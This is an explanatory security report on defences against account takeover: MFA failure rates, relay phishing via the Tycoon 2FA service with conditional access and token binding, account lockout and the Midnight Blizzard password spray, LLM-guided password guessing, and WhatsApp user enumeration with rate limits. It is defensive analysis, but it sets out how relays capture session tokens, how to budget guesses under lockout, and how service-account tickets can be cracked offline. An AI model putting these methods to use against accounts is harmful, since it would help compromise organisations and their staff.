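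Even people who know about the stronger methods often don't use them. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, reports that 87% of surveyed security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with passwords. Okta ran the survey with Yubico, which makes security keys, and both companies benefit if the gap alarms employers.

Attackers are also adapting to passkeys. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who used passkeys as a pretext to trick people out of their accounts, and then arranged to keep passing MFA themselves. A passkey can work as designed and still fail to protect an account if the user or a help desk lets an attacker register a new one. The block rates for security keys don't cover this, because they measure attempts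 to pass the existing check.

### Why these rates may not hold for AI agents

Both data sets end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bots in Google's study mostly tried passwords and then stopped, and the people who attacked individual accounts had limited time. Doerfler and colleagues call their results a snapshot of an arms race.

An AI agent could research each victim, write a convincing message and answer the victim's questions, as a targeted attacker does, but as cheaply as a bot. If so, Google's figures for targeted attacks might become a better guide to ordinary ones. The attacker's success rate would then rise from 4% to 24% against text codes, and from 1% to 10% against push prompts. This is a rough guess at the direction and size of the change, since neither study tested an agent. Security keys and passkeys should resist these attacks better at the login page, because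 a more persuasive message doesn't help a fake site obtain a valid signature.

More recent figures don't settle the question, because most of the attacks they cover still weren't carried out by autonomous agents. Microsoft (2026), drawing on its data for July 2025 to June 2026, says that AI-orchestrated activity remains low in volume and that people still direct most complex intrusions. In the AI-orchestrated intrusions it observed that resembled an automated ransomware attack from July, the attackers got in through internet-facing services with known software flaws, which MFA on staff accounts would not have prevented. However, Geller (2026), in *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says*, reports Okta's view that getting around identity controls remains hackers' top priority even as they use AI more. Okta has an obvious interest in that conclusion,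 but the access-broker figures are consistent with it.

### What happens to 10,000 stolen passwords

Attackers who had valid passwords for 10,000 accounts, tried each one once, and faced no other obstacle would get into all of the accounts without MFA. With MFA, at the measured rates, the number they would get into varies widely by method and attacker.

| Source of the rate | MFA method | Accounts that fall |
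|---|---|---|
| No MFA | None | 10,000 |
| Microsoft, leaked passwords | All methods in the sample | 144 |
| Microsoft, leaked passwords | Text message | 166 |
| Microsoft, leaked passwords | App notification | 97 |
| Google, bulk phishing | Text message | 400 |
| Google, bulk phishing | Push prompt | 100 |
| Google, targeted attacks | Text message | 2,400 |
| Google, targeted attacks | Push prompt | 1,000 |

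Attackers don't try every password they steal. Google found new sign-in activity on only 20.4% of accounts with phished passwords during its study. If that share applied here and every sign-in came from an attacker, attackers would compromise 2,040 accounts without MFA and, at Microsoft's average rate, about 29 with it. But an AI agent could try every password with little effort, which would bring the totals back towards those in the table.

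Microsoft's overall rates measure the risk to ordinary work accounts, most of whose passwords had not been leaked. Over the five months, they imply about 101 hijackings per 10,000 accounts without MFA and fewer than one with it.

An attacker needs only one account to get a foothold in a company. In the earlier example of the engineering firm, password spraying produced four valid passwords. Without MFA, any of them would let the attacker in. If MFA fails at Microsoft's average rate of 1.44% and the attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 6% chance of getting into at least one of the four accounts. At Google's rates for targeted attacks, the chance is 34% with push prompts and 67% with text messages. The chance also rises with the number of stolen passwords, reaching 25% with 20 passwords even at Microsoft's rate.

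## Conditional access and token binding against the Tycoon 2FA phishing service

Most kinds of MFA fail against relay phishing, in which a fake login page passes everything to the real site. Conditional access and token binding are further defences against it. The Tycoon 2FA service is a useful case for judging them because criminals rented it to run relay phishing against Microsoft and Google accounts on a very large scale.

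### A phishing service for rent

Tycoon 2FA appeared in August 2023. Its operators advertised on Telegram and Signal and charged from $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, according to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026). Customers got a web panel that provided ready-made copies of login pages and displayed each victim's password and stolen session. They had to arrange the phishing emails themselves, but otherwise needed little technical skill.

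By mid-2025, Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023. That total equals only 0.3% of the emails blocked in that month, so the service could succeed even though almost every message failed.

In March 2026 Microsoft used a US court order to seize 330 of Tycoon 2FA's domains. Europol, the EU's police agency, brought the partners together, and police in six European countries seized infrastructure.

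CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity against the company's customers fell to 25% of its earlier level for two days and then returned to normal. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) reports 11,199 detected attempts in July 2025 but only 885 in the month before the takedown, so most of the decline in its data came before the police acted. Okta's detections rose to 1,470 in the weeks after the takedown and fell to 631 in April. The two companies have different customers, which may explain why their findings differ. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) found that criminals also kept using copies of the Tycoon 2FA code.

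### How the relay obtains the token

Suppose an accountant at the engineering firm clicks a link in a fake invoice email. The page looks like the firm's Microsoft login, but it runs on the attacker's server. When the accountant types the password, the server passes it to Microsoft's real login service. Microsoft asks for a code or sends a push prompt, the fake page displays the same request, and the accountant completes it. Because the password and second factor are both correct, Microsoft issues a session token to the computer that made the login request, which is the attacker's server.

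In a browser, the token is usually a cookie, a short piece of text that the attacker can load into another browser. Changing the victim's password doesn't necessarily end the session. Microsoft advises companies to also revoke the victim's active sessions and check for authenticator apps that the attacker may have added.

During the relayed login, Microsoft sees the internet address and device details of the attacker's server instead of those of the accountant's laptop. Conditional access rules can use that difference to refuse the login before Microsoft issues a token.

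### Checks during the login

A location rule could allow logins only from the firm's offices and private network, which would stop a relay on a rented server. Allowing any address in the firm's country would stop much less, because attackers can rent an address there. CrowdStrike found that Tycoon 2FA's automated logins typically came from one hosting provider, M247 Europe, so blocking that provider would have helped for a while. But Okta saw the service's infrastructure spread to new providers within a day or two of the takedown. Trusted locations can also be a source of attacks. *Secure Every Sign-In Through Conditional Access Policies*, by the IT services company ProArch, describes malicious logins from a location that its client had marked as trusted.

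A stronger check is to require device compliance, which admits only devices that the company manages and that meet its security settings. Practical 365's *Modern Controls Protecting Against Modern Attacks* explains that even the weaker rule of admitting any device registered with the company blocks a relay, because the attacker's server isn't registered. An attacker could try to register the server, although the article's author has rarely seen this. A commenter on Microsoft Tech Community argues that a phishing site could feasibly register a new device, so companies also need to control registration. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 4 Weak Conditional Access Policies* (2026) adds that some limited actions, such as reading device information, are exempt from a rule that requires only a compliant device.

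Sign-in risk scoring uses signals such as an unusual location or device to estimate whether a login is genuine. Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) recommends it against relay phishing. Its value depends on the response to a high score. A common response is to require MFA, which is among the five basic policies in Red Canary's *Getting started with Conditional Access*. An ordinary MFA prompt does little, because the relay passes it to the victim just as it passed the first. Blocking the login or requiring a passkey would work better. ProArch describes a client whose software correctly flagged a high-risk login but had no rule to block it, and the attacker opened files before anyone intervened.

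Okta says relay kits cannot defeat passkeys or its own product, FastPass. This is a vendor's claim, but it holds for passkeys because they are tied to the real site's address. The protection disappears if the real site also accepts a weaker login method. In June 2026 the security company CloudSEK got into the control panel of BigBear 2.0, another rented relay service. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) reports that BigBear's fake pages disabled security keys so that victims would fall back on a method the relay could pass on. The panel held 4,148 stolen session cookies and 474 complete logins in which the service had defeated MFA. A company therefore has to require passkeys, not just offer them to staff. Compass Security regularly finds companies that don't require phishing-resistant MFA even for administrators.

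### Cutting off a stolen session

Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that even a passkey doesn't help if malware on the accountant's laptop copies the cookie after a normal login. A device compliance check may not help either if the laptop has already passed it and the application accepts the resulting token from anywhere.

Continuous access evaluation can reduce how long a stolen token works. In Entra ID, a device uses a sign-in token to obtain access tokens for particular applications. Microsoft says in its documentation that sign-in tokens can last for weeks or months, but that a company can revoke them. The company can revoke an access token early only if the application supports continuous access evaluation, and other applications keep accepting the token until it expires.

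Revocation also depends on a person or software detecting the theft, and an attacker who needs ten minutes to copy a mailbox may have finished by then.

### How token binding works

Google's version of token binding for websites is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe the design, which works in four steps:

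1. At login, Chrome uses a security chip in the computer to create a public key and a private key. The private key cannot leave the computer.
2. Chrome sends the public key to the website, which links it to the session.
3. The website issues a cookie that expires after a short time.
4. To get the next cookie, Chrome proves that it still has the private key by signing a fresh value from the website.

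Chrome sends this proof only when it renews the cookie. Other requests carry just the cookie, so a stolen copy works until it expires, but the thief cannot renew it without the private key. If a site's cookies last ten minutes, the thief has at most ten minutes, whereas an ordinary cookie can work for weeks.

Microsoft's version of token binding for Entra ID is Token Protection, a conditional access setting. When a user registers a device, Entra ID issues a sign-in token called a Primary Refresh Token. Office 365 IT Pros' *Token Protection Extends to Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK Sessions* (2025) explains that this token is tied to a key in the device's security chip. When Token Protection is on, Entra ID accepts only bound sign-in tokens when a protected application requests access. The setting doesn't bind the access tokens that applications receive afterwards, so a thief may be able to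 use a copied one until it expires.

Token Protection resists a relay better than DBSC does. It relies on a device the user has already registered, so it would refuse the attacker's server. DBSC creates its key during the login, and in a relayed login the attacker's server takes the place of the browser. That server could create its own key, or pose as an older browser and receive an ordinary cookie. DBSC is therefore mainly a defence against malware that copies cookies, the threat Ackerman and colleagues describe. They are working on a way to bind sessions to a key the site already trusts, which could also help against relays.

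### Which applications and devices support it

| System | Devices | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| DBSC in Chrome | Windows since April 2026; macOS rollout since August 2026 | Websites that have added support |
| Token Protection in installed apps | Windows, macOS, iPhone and iPad | Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams; on Windows, also Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365 |
| Token Protection in browsers (preview) | Windows 11 and managed Macs, with Edge or Chrome | Five Microsoft websites, including the Azure and Entra administration sites |

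Google turned DBSC on by default for Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows in May 2026, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Belfiore (2026) reports in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* that the Mac version followed in August.

Microsoft made Token Protection generally available for installed apps on Apple devices the same month, according to *Token Protection* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Browser support is still narrow, so the accountant could have a bound token in the Outlook app but an unbound one when reading the same mailbox in Chrome. Tycoon 2FA imitated browser logins, so a firm that turns on Token Protection for its apps still needs a compliant-device or passkey rule for browsers.

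Turning the setting on can also disrupt work. In the browser preview, it blocks some unsupported sites that use the same Azure service, such as Power BI. Microsoft's *Token Protection deployment guide* for Apple devices warns that Apple's own Mail and Calendar apps don't work with it.

Few websites outside Google use DBSC so far. Report URI, a web-security service, has offered it at every login since 1 September 2026, and 67.7% of its active sessions were bound later that month (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). The rest used browsers that did not take up the offer. A thief who copied ten of the site's sessions at random would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one that was unbound. Most of the site's users are developers and security professionals, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

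### Ways around the rules

Legacy protocols, such as older ways of fetching email, use a username and password and don't support MFA. Tycoon 2FA captured passwords as well as tokens, so an attacker who lost the session could still try the password over a legacy protocol. Blocking these protocols is the first policy on Red Canary's list. ProArch reports one wave of attacks with more than 9,000 automated legacy logins.

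Device-code login is a newer problem. It exists for televisions and command-line tools, where typing a password is awkward or impossible. The device displays a code, the user enters it and logs in on a phone or laptop, and the service sends tokens to the first device. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts this process and persuades the victim to enter the code. The victim logs in on Microsoft's real site, so a passkey works normally and doesn't stop the attack.

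eSentire's *Tycoon 2FA Operators Adopt OAuth Device Code Phishing* (2026) describes an April campaign that combined the Tycoon 2FA kit with this method. Another rented service, EvilTokens, specialised in it. EvilTokens had hit 12,000 accounts by the time Microsoft disrupted it in September, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*. A conditional access rule can block device-code login for everyone who doesn't need it, but Compass Security regularly finds that companies have no such rule.

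Some accounts are deliberately exempt. Companies keep emergency accounts so that a faulty rule can't lock out every administrator, and Microsoft tells customers to exclude them from Token Protection. Machine credentials often need exceptions too.

An attacker may also pretend to use a device that the rule doesn't cover. Token Protection applies only to Windows and Apple devices, so the *Token Protection deployment guide* (2026) for web apps recommends blocking unknown platforms and requiring compliant devices on known ones. The compliance requirement matters because conditional access identifies the platform from information the device supplies. Microsoft's *Conditional Access conditions* warns that this information is unverified.

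Malware on a compliant laptop is the hardest case. Ackerman and colleagues say that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies. With token binding, the malware can't take the private key away, but it may be able to use the open session on the laptop. This is still an improvement over a cookie that works anywhere for weeks, because the attacker has to keep working through the laptop and loses access when it is off. Endpoint protection on the laptop may also detect the malware.

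### How much these policies reduce theft

There is much less evidence on these controls than on MFA. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions that DBSC protects, but they give no figure, and all three work for Google. They also don't say whether thieves moved to unprotected sessions instead. Report URI's 67.7% is the share of sessions that were bound, and doesn't measure how many thefts binding prevented.

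The evidence for location rules, device compliance and risk scoring consists of vendors' recommendations and individual cases. Microsoft recommends risk-based rules without giving a block rate, and ProArch's cases involve clients that called on its security team. Microsoft's documentation explains how Token Protection and continuous access evaluation work but reports no measured effect. Based on how they work, device compliance, Token Protection and required passkeys look like hard barriers to a basic relay. How often they stop one in practice also depends on exceptions and configuration, which none of these sources measured.

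### What an AI agent would need

Relay phishing already requires little skill, so an AI agent's main advantages would probably be better messages and faster use of stolen sessions. CrowdStrike says Tycoon 2FA's operators typically used generative AI to make decoy pages. The table shows what an agent would still need at each check.

| Control | What the agent would need | In a network without a cloud identity provider |
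|---|---|---|
| Location rule | An address in an allowed place | Possible on a local login service with simulated addresses |
| Device compliance | Control of a compliant device, or a way to register one | Possible in part, with device certificates |
| Sign-in risk scoring | A login that resembles the user's usual ones | Only a rough imitation |
| Continuous access evaluation | Enough speed to finish before revocation | Only an imitation |
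| Token Protection | Control of the registered device | Not possible, because it is part of Entra ID |
| DBSC | Control of the user's device, or a relayed login | Possible on an internal website |
| Required passkey | A stolen session, a device-code login or a newly registered passkey | Possible on a local login service |

The builders of Zero Energy could have included several of these controls without a cloud identity provider. DBSC would be among the easier to add, because Helme's team has published an open-source library for the server side. A virtual machine with an emulated security chip could probably run the browser side.

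Risk scoring is the hardest of these controls to reproduce. Microsoft can compare a login with activity across a huge number of accounts, while a closed test network has only a few simulated users with no real history. If testers wrote their own scoring rule, the result would depend largely on the threshold they chose. Relay phishing also needs a victim, so the network would need simulated users who sometimes click the link and complete the MFA prompt.

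## Account lockout and the password spraying of Microsoft in 2023

Password spraying works if any employee has chosen a weak password, whereas relay phishing needs an employee to fall for a fake page. Account lockout is the usual defence against spraying. In late 2023 Russian state hackers got into Microsoft's corporate email after a spray that made too few guesses on each account to trigger a block.

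### From a test account to executives' email

Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments attribute it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In its first disclosure, Microsoft (2024) said the spray began in late November 2023. The attackers got into an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's own area of Microsoft's cloud, with its own users and rules. From there they reached a very small percentage of Microsoft's corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. They copied emails and attachments, and at first they seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about six weeks after the spray began.

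In guidance for other defenders published on 25 January, Microsoft (2024) explained how the attack worked:

1. The attackers tried a few passwords on a limited number of accounts. They sent the attempts through residential proxies, which route traffic through internet addresses that ordinary people also use.
2. One guess opened a test account that had no MFA.
3. Through that account, the attackers took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
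4. They created more applications, and a new user account to approve them.
5. They used the old application to grant a role that allows access to mailboxes, and then collected email through the applications.

MFA on the executives' accounts would have made no difference, because the applications could read the mail without logging in as the executives. The attackers got in through the weak password, and they could then reach the mail because a forgotten test application had far too much access.

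In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used secrets found in the stolen email to reach some source code and internal systems. Customers had shared some of those secrets with Microsoft by email. The group also increased some parts of its attack, including password sprays, as much as tenfold between January and February.

### Missing controls and controls that never triggered

MFA was clearly missing. Microsoft says its current policies would make the same team turn on MFA and "our active protections" in such a tenant. This suggests that other protections were missing too, but Microsoft doesn't name them.

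Account lockout was probably active in the test tenant. Microsoft's documentation says that smart lockout, the version in its cloud login service, is always on for every customer. Microsoft also says the attackers kept their attempts low to avoid blocks based on the number of failures. If smart lockout was running, it worked as designed, and the attackers made too few failed attempts to trigger it.

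Blocking known bad addresses would have had little effect, because the proxy addresses changed quickly. The proxies may have made the logins look odd, since one user seemed to connect from many unrelated places. Microsoft sells software that raises alerts on such patterns, but doesn't say whether that software was monitoring the test tenant. Its alert for password spraying triggers only after a spray succeeds. Microsoft found the intrusion by reviewing mailbox activity and audit logs, well after the login stage.

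### How lockout counts failures

Lockout has three main settings. The threshold is the number of failed logins that locks an account. The observation window is the time after a failed login before the count returns to zero. The duration is how long the account stays locked.

Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* gives the default in Active Directory as zero, which means that accounts never lock, and suggests ten failed sign-ins as a starting point. Microsoft's *KB5020282—Account lockout available for built-in local administrators* (2022) recommends locking an account for ten minutes after ten failed sign-ins within ten minutes.

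Microsoft announced on Microsoft Tech Community that it had lowered its recommended lockout threshold for Windows Server 2025 from ten failed logins to three. The US Defense Department's configuration rules also require three or fewer, according to STIG Viewer (2026), a website that republishes them. Microsoft's *Reset account lockout counter after* recommends resetting the count of failed logins after 15 minutes, and *Account lockout duration* recommends locking the account for about as long.

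Smart lockout in Entra ID doesn't count a wrong password again if someone has just tried it, so a phone that keeps sending an old password doesn't lock its owner out. It also counts failures separately for familiar and unfamiliar locations. After the first lockout ends, a single further failure locks the account again, and repeated lockouts last longer. Microsoft keeps the rate of increase secret so attackers can't plan around it.

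The NIST standard *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the edition that Temoshok and colleagues published in July 2025, instead allows at most 100 consecutive failures on an account. The service must then disable the password until the user sets up a new one. The count should reset after a successful login, but it does not reset over time.

| System or advice | Threshold | When the count resets | Length of lockout |
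|---|---|---|---|
| Active Directory default | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Microsoft's 2022 advice for Windows | 10 | After 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Stricter Windows settings | 3 | After 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Entra smart lockout default | 10 (3 for US government tenants) | Not stated | 1 minute at first, then longer |
| NIST | At most 100 | After a successful login | Until the user sets up a new password |

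### The guess budget

These settings determine how many guesses an attacker can make without locking anyone out. If an account locks on the Tth failed login, the attacker can fail T − 1 times, wait for the window W to pass and start again. Across N accounts, that allows about N × (T − 1) guesses per window.

The engineering firm from the earlier example has 2,000 accounts. With a threshold of ten, an attacker gets 2,000 × 9 = 18,000 guesses every ten minutes, compared with 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 every 15 minutes with a threshold of three.

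| | 10 failures, 10-minute window | 3 failures, 15-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses per window | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| Guesses per day | 2,592,000 | 384,000 |
| Guesses per day on each account | 1,296 | 192 |
| Time to try 100 passwords on every account | 1 hour 50 minutes | 12 hours 15 minutes |

In practice, an attacker can safely make slightly fewer guesses than the lockout threshold allows, because employees' typing mistakes count towards it too. An attacker who uses all the allowed guesses on an account will lock it as soon as its owner mistypes the password.

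Adding AI agents doesn't allow more guesses against the same accounts, because the service counts each account's failures no matter who makes them. Under the stricter settings, 100 agents attacking the firm would have to share the 4,000 guesses, 40 each, and would lock accounts if they failed to coordinate. A single simple program could make all 4,000 guesses in 15 minutes, which is fewer than five per second. Extra agents could help the attacker find more usernames or attack more companies, which increases N. They could also spread the guesses over more addresses, but that affects address blocking and request caps rather than lockout.

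Under NIST's rule, the number of guesses an attacker can make depends on how often the account's owner logs in. An employee who logs in every morning resets the count, so an attacker could make up to 99 guesses a day on that account, but only 99 in total on an abandoned one. The stricter Windows settings would allow 192 guesses a day on the abandoned account for as long as nobody noticed. Midnight Blizzard got in through a neglected account like this, and a lower threshold with a short window would probably only have slowed the group down.

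The number of accounts matters as much as the lockout threshold. If one employee in 500 has a password on the attacker's short list, an attacker who sprays 2,000 accounts has a 98% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 4% for an attacker who sprays 20. A test network with only a few simulated users could make lockout look much more effective than it would be in a large company.

### Better guesses

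An attacker with a fixed number of guesses does better by choosing more likely passwords. Mazin, Zorin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing*, improved the instructions given to a small language model trained on leaked passwords. The best new instructions raised the share of test-set passwords matched within 20,000 guesses from 2.02% to 8.48%.

Their attacker works offline on a stolen database of scrambled passwords, where lockout doesn't apply. Trying 20,000 guesses on each account through a login page would take about 15 days under the looser Windows settings and 104 days under the stricter ones, so lockout is quite effective against long lists of generic guesses.

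Account lockout is much less effective when the attacker knows something about each user. In August 2025, *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang) presented PassLLM, which adapts existing language models to password guessing. Given personal information about each user, PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 tries, depending on the dataset.

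An old password is even more useful than personal information. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) studies attackers who use a person's leaked password from one site to try to get into their account on another. Many people reuse a password exactly, and others change it slightly, for instance from Shark0301 to shark03. Li and Wang trained a model on pairs of passwords from the same person. It tries the leaked password first, then likely variations and popular passwords. The table shows the share of accounts whose passwords it guessed. The second group is mainly users of a web-hosting service, whom Li and Wang expect to be more careful about security.

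| Guesses per account | Ordinary users | Security-savvy users | Ordinary users who changed the password | Security-savvy users who changed the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.98% | 22.95% | 19.72% | 5.91% |
| 100 | 47.10% | 26.61% | 25.40% | 10.26% |
| 1,000 | 50.72% | 31.24% | 30.62% | 15.89% |

Limiting an attacker to 10 guesses instead of 100 lowers the success rate against ordinary users only from 47% to 43%. Even a lockout threshold of three lets the attacker try the leaked password itself, which was correct for 16% to 34% of users in most of Li and Wang's tests. They note that ten of the most visited websites allowed between 120 and 1,440 login attempts a day, so an attacker could make 100 guesses within a day.

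These rates probably overstate the danger to a company. The passwords Li and Wang tested leaked between 2011 and 2021, mostly from consumer websites, and the tests covered only people whose email addresses appeared in more than one leak. A firm that refuses common and leaked passwords, as NIST requires, would do better. But an attacker can succeed with much lower rates. PassLLM's results would give 251 to 633 accounts at a firm of 2,000. At one-fiftieth of that success rate, the attacker would still get into 5 to 13 accounts, unless MFA stopped the logins.

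AI agents could make these tailored attacks less work. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models could collect personal details about a victim from social media without human help and use them to guess likely passwords. Researching 2,000 employees by hand would take a team weeks, but agents could divide the work among themselves. Having many agents does help the attacker here, because the research happens away from the login page and doesn't count toward a lockout.

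There is less evidence that a general-purpose model guesses passwords well by itself. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) tested three small open models that had not been specially trained to guess passwords, and they guessed fewer than 1.5% of passwords within ten tries. Those models were far weaker than the ones behind today's agents, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent could do now. An agent could also run a specialised guesser such as PassLLM as one of its tools.

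### The cost of strict lockout

Anyone who can reach a login page and knows the account names can lock people out. Microsoft warns that an attacker could lock every account in an organisation this way without knowing any valid password.

Stricter settings make this easier. To keep all 2,000 employees of the engineering firm locked out, an attacker needs 24,000 failed logins an hour if accounts lock for 15 minutes after three failures, and 120,000 if they lock for ten minutes after ten failures. If accounts lock after three failures and stay locked until an administrator unlocks them, one burst of 6,000 failed logins can stop the whole firm from working until the help desk catches up.

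Low thresholds can also lock out legitimate users when there is no attack, because some programs retry a failed login automatically and each retry can count as another failure. Microsoft therefore considers it reasonable for some organisations to turn lockout off, provided they require complex passwords and can reliably detect a series of failed logins. A test network without lockout isn't necessarily unrealistic, though it may differ from most companies' networks.

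Under NIST's higher limit, an attacker would need 200,000 failed logins to disable every password at the firm, but recovery would take longer because each employee would have to set up a new password. NIST lets services add measures that make deliberate lockouts less likely.

Entra ID's separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar locations address the same problem. If an attacker abroad uses up the allowance for unfamiliar locations, the accountant can usually still log in from the office, though Microsoft doesn't guarantee this. For companies that also run Active Directory, Microsoft recommends setting the lockout threshold there at least two or three times as high as in the cloud. Guesses against the cloud login then trigger smart lockout before they can lock the accounts that employees use inside the network.

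### Accounts that escape lockout

Windows has traditionally exempted its built-in Administrator account from lockout so that someone can always log in to fix a problem. This leaves a powerful account open to unlimited password guessing. An October 2022 update added a setting that lets the local Administrator account lock too, though the lock blocks only logins over the network. Microsoft turns the setting on by default only on computers set up with that update or a later one. Computers set up earlier remain exposed unless an administrator turns the setting on.

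Cloud applications, such as the one Midnight Blizzard took over, use machine credentials. User lockout doesn't protect these credentials, but they are usually long and random, which makes them hard to guess. An attacker is more likely to steal one or, as in the Microsoft case, to use an account that can control the application.

Service accounts in Active Directory are more exposed. These are ordinary directory accounts that programs use, for example to run a database or a nightly backup. The normal lockout policy applies to them, but a lockout stops the program, so administrators have a reason to give these accounts looser rules.

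Even a strict lockout rule does not stop an attacker from guessing service account passwords offline. Any user who has logged in to the domain can ask the directory for a ticket to a service, and the directory encrypts part of that ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. An attacker with access to the domain can request a ticket and test guesses against it without causing a failed login. The 20,000 guesses that would take weeks or months at a login page then take moments. A long random password protects these accounts much better than any lockout setting, and it adds little inconvenience because no one has to remember it.

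## Rate limits and the enumeration of WhatsApp's users

Account lockout responds to failed logins, so it doesn't stop an attacker who only looks up which accounts exist or which machines are on a network. A rate limit can restrict these lookups because it counts requests whether or not they succeed. WhatsApp's contact lookup shows how much a stranger can collect when a service has no effective limit.

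### 63 billion lookups from one server

WhatsApp has to tell users which of their contacts have the app. If a user gives permission, the app uploads the phone numbers in the address book, and WhatsApp's servers reply with the ones that belong to registered users. A stranger can submit made-up numbers to the same service to find out who has an account, which security researchers call enumeration.

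Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, tried to enumerate WhatsApp's users worldwide. The team, mostly from the University of Vienna, adapted an unofficial WhatsApp client to send lookups straight to the company's servers. They generated 63.17 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and submitted them in batches of 50,000. All the lookups came from one university server with a single IP address, using five sessions at a time. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second, so the five together could check about 125 million an hour.

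Researchers enumerated 3.55 billion WhatsApp accounts. About 57% had a public profile picture, and 2.3 million had Chinese numbers, although China bans WhatsApp. A list like this is useful to criminals because it separates working numbers from unused ones. The researchers deleted the data before publishing.

Gegenhuber and colleagues did not try to hide, and they expected WhatsApp to block them quickly. WhatsApp blocked them only once, with a temporary ban that they attributed to their own mistake. They had told Meta, WhatsApp's owner, in September 2024 that these interfaces seemed to have little or no rate limiting. In July 2025 they confirmed that large-scale enumeration still worked from the same server. Meta began discussing the problem with them only around the end of August, days before they planned to publish.

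### How rate limits count requests

The simplest kind of rate limit is a fixed window, which allows a set number of requests in each period, such as 100 a minute. The count resets to zero when a new period starts, so a program can send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and 100 more in the first second of the next. Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared*, a vendor's guide, warns that a fixed window can let through twice the limit this way.

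A token bucket avoids that problem. Each caller has a bucket of tokens, every request uses one, and the bucket refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists a capacity of 100 tokens and a refill rate of 20 a second for most read-only requests to Amazon's virtual machine rental service. A program can send 100 requests at once and then 20 a second, and any requests beyond that fail. With a bucket of B tokens and a refill rate of r tokens a second, sending N requests takes (N − B)/r seconds. At Amazon's settings, 10,000 requests take a little over eight minutes.

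The service also has to decide which requests to count together. A limit per internet address would have stopped the Vienna team, but a whole office may share one address, and an attacker can spread requests over many. A limit per account is harder to get around if accounts are hard to create in bulk, as on WhatsApp, where each one needs a phone number. For programs, the service can set a limit per key. Anyone who steals a key then shares the owner's allowance, and if the thief uses it up, the owner's program starts to fail and someone may investigate.

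A rate limit on requests can also fail when each request carries many phone numbers. Each of the Vienna team's requests carried 50,000, so the five sessions together sent less than one request a second. Amazon's limit of 20 requests a second would not have slowed them. WhatsApp needed to count the phone numbers in each request.

### The same search with a token bucket

Suppose WhatsApp gave each account a bucket of 120,000 lookups that refilled at 60,000 a day. That refill rate is realistic, since Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2026) report in conference slides that earlier researchers met a limit of 60,000 a day in September 2019. The table compares five accounts under this hypothetical limit with five sessions that each check 7,000 numbers a second.

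| Numbers to check | No effective limit | Token bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (staff of the engineering firm) | Less than a second | Less than a second |
| 488 million (a leaked list of Facebook users) | 4 hours | 4.5 years |
| 2.87 billion (all possible US mobile numbers) | 23 hours | 26 years |
| 63.17 billion (the full search) | 21 days | 577 years |

The times without a limit are close to the researchers' own, which were five hours for the Facebook list, a day for the US numbers and less than a month for the whole world.

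The limit makes the full search impractical with five accounts, but it doesn't protect the engineering firm. An attacker who already has the phone numbers of its 2,000 employees can check them all from one account without reaching the limit. More accounts would also speed up the full search, though finishing in 21 days would take about 46,000.

A cap on attempts is also less effective against an attacker who chooses guesses well, as with password guessing. Austria allows mobile numbers of several lengths, which gave the Vienna team 511 billion candidates for a country of about 9 million people. The team worked out which blocks of numbers were in use and cut the list to 480 million, roughly a thousandth of the original.

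It is unclear why the 2019 limit did not stop the Vienna team. The earlier researchers had automated the official app, while Gegenhuber and colleagues queried the servers directly. WhatsApp may have since relaxed the limit, or may never have applied it to direct queries. In its statement, the company said only that the researchers used a new method that "exceeded our intended limits".

### What Meta changed

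WhatsApp now estimates how many different accounts each user has looked up over the life of their own account, and it caps that total. This separates normal use from enumeration better than counting all lookups. A phone that rechecks 300 contacts every day makes 109,500 lookups a year but looks up only 300 people, while a scraper making as many lookups checks a different phone number nearly every time.

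A lifetime cap also removes the benefit of waiting. A token bucket refills, so a patient attacker can eventually check any list. If the cap were 100,000 numbers per account, checking all 63.17 billion numbers would take more than 600,000 WhatsApp accounts, no matter how slowly the attacker went. WhatsApp hasn't published the actual cap. The company also feeds the estimates into machine-learning models used to detect scrapers early, and it limits how many public profile pictures and status texts a user can retrieve over time.

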